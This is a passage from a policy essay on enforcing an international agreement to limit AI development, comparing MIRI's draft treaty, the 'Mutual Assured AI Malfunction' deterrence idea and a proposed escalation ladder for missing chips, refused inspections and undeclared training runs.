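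The draft borrows its challenge inspections from the chemical weapons treaty, but it requires the whole Council to approve each one, whereas the treaty lets an inspection go ahead unless its council votes to stop it. The draft's Council begins with two members, the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. Once the Council approves an inspection, the host must open the site within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and inspect people and vehicles leaving it. No country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

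The draft attaches no specific penalty to refusing an inspection. The breaches that can justify protective action include forbidden training, undeclared chips and banned research, but not violations of the article on inspections. A refusal would therefore either count as evidence of another breach or go to the Council as a violation in its own right. Because all the Council's proactive decisions need consensus, a Council member that refused an inspection could probably veto the finding against it.

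Protective actions range from cyber sabotage and chip seizures to military strikes. A member may take them if there is credible evidence that a state or other actor is pursuing superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or is about to. They must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, so except in an emergency the member must first try measures such as trade sanctions. The member must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping. The other members agree not to retaliate, and the Council reviews each action.

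Under the draft treaty, a member can take protective action, such as an airstrike, without the Council's approval. Collective responses, such as extra monitoring, do need that approval, so they are easier to block, at least when the suspect is the United States or China. A member could still impose sanctions on its own, but the treaty would work better if its mildest steps were the hardest to veto.

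The draft also presumes that any unauthorised development beyond its training limits aims at superintelligence. The enforcer therefore doesn't have to prove intent, but a run slightly over 10^24 FLOP falls in the same category as one a thousand times larger. Only the proportionality requirement gives a defector a reason to stop at the smaller run.

### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a deterrent that does not depend on a treaty. They argue that states would sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI, and that rivals who expect this will hold back. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could begin with covert interference in a training run, then escalate to cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, and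 finally to physical attacks. They want governments to make these steps clear to each other in advance and to build data centres away from cities.

Critics replied that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI development advances gradually, with no obvious moment to strike. The threat of a strike therefore works better against large breaches than small ones. For example, few governments would bomb a building over 24 undeclared chips.

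Covert sabotage can be proportionate to a small violation, but the defector may not recognise it as a penalty. If a hidden cluster keeps crashing, its owner may blame the hardware, and then the sabotage won't deter further violations. The saboteur must also find the cluster first, and attacking it may reveal access to the defector's systems that the saboteur would need against a larger project.

The proposal and MIRI's draft both allow force as the final response, and the draft adds conditions on the evidence for it, its purpose and when it must stop. An agreement with no responses between a diplomatic question and an attack on a data centre would leave a lot of room for salami tactics.

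### One ladder for three tests

An agreement could combine these measures. It could have an inspectorate with a permanent head and a review panel of member states that excludes both the accuser and the accused. Following the chemical weapons model, each step would go ahead unless three-quarters of the panel voted to stop it. Members would hold suspended trade controls and restore them a quarter at a time.

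| Test | First response | Who decides, and by when | Evidence needed | If unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A site with 20,000 H100s is 400 short (2%) | Deliveries to the operator stop, and inspectors check serial numbers | Automatic. The head of the inspectorate closes or escalates the case by day 5 | The monthly count, then delivery and scrap records | On day 10 the operator switches off four chips for each one missing. On day 20 the first quarter of the controls returns |
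| A state refuses an inspection | Deliveries to the whole country stop | Automatic after 24 hours. The panel can intervene until day 3 | The refusal itself, and the refusal of any alternative | A quarter of the controls returns on day 3 and another each week |
| An undeclared run of 10^24 FLOP | An order to switch off the cluster and preserve its records | The head of the inspectorate within 24 hours, the panel within 72 | Two independent signs for the order, then a third sign or an inspection for penalties | All the controls return, and members may consider force |

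In the first case, the missing chips could finish MIRI's forbidden run in 72 days. Because inspectors count monthly, the chips may already have been gone for 30 days, which would leave six weeks. A mistake in the records is the most likely explanation, so the ladder starts with a check of the paperwork. If the operator can show destruction certificates for all 400 chips, the inspectorate corrects the register and adds the error to the yearly total. If more than 100 are still unexplained on day 10, the operator switches off up to 1,600 chips, losing as much as $96,000 a day in rental value. On day 20, when the missing chips could have completed 69% of the run, the government becomes responsible for the shortfall.

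A refused inspection needs less investigation because both sides can see it. The host has 24 hours to offer an alternative that would protect a genuine secret, such as letting inspectors seal the exits and read the power meters. After that, the members treat the site as if it held a violation, and the panel considers only whether the request was abusive. In a similar case in February 1993, the International Atomic Energy Agency demanded access to two suspected North Korean sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and by 1 April the agency had reported it to the Security Council. Despite this fast referral, the Council only called on North Korea to reconsider and imposed no penalty.

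The response to an undeclared training run should start above the mildest level. In the earlier example, two independent signs made a violation about 77% likely. That can justify a reversible order to switch off the cluster, but not a full set of sanctions.

Penalties should give a state that has already broken the agreement a reason to go no further (marginal deterrence). If it stops the training run and hands over every saved copy of the model that it admits to having, it should get back half of the trade it would otherwise lose. If it finishes the run, sanctions should last longer for each tenfold increase in the run's size, so that a state that has reached 10^24 FLOP still has a reason not to go on to 10^26. The panel can certify the evidence, but it can neither order nor prevent an attack.

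The ladder of penalties is weakest when the violator is the United States or China, because the other country would have to impose most of the penalty. A panel finding would mainly help that other country persuade third countries to impose penalties too.

### Accidents and the use of the full tolerance

Fixed rules will sometimes penalise an accident. If inspectors count the chips at 200 sites every month with a 5% false-alarm rate, they will stop deliveries to about ten honest operators each month. If serial-number checks clear 19 out of 20 of them within five days, about six honest cases a year will still go on to the next penalty. Members would have to compensate those operators, and they should not penalise a government until someone has inspected the chips in person.

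Leaving each case to the members' discretion might cause more crises, because the suspected state would have to ask why its rivals had chosen to act against it, and other states would read a decision not to act as weakness. A freeze that applies to everyone is less insulting, but it could still come at a dangerous moment, such as a military confrontation over Taiwan. The panel can stop a step partly for this reason. If it did so often, each vote would again show how much the members were willing to overlook, which is the problem automatic steps are meant to solve.

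To encourage operators to admit mistakes, the agreement could waive the penalty for an operator that reports an error before inspectors announce a visit. The missing chips would still count towards the yearly total, because otherwise a defector could report each theft as a mistake.

A defector can plan around a published tolerance, but random error makes it risky to use all of it. If a site's tolerance is 300 chips a year and its monthly error is 30 chips, a defector that accepts a 5% risk of exceeding the tolerance can take only about 130 chips a year.

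Members should set the tolerance on the assumption that a defector will hide as many chips as it allows. If 320 hidden chips are too many, the tolerance for a whole country has to stay below 320. With ten sites and a 5% false-alarm rate, that is possible only if each site's monthly error is below about 18 chips. Inspectors should also investigate a random sample of discrepancies within the tolerance, so that a defector can't be sure a small one will be ignored. Keeping the tolerance secret would not help for long, because a defector could find it by testing.
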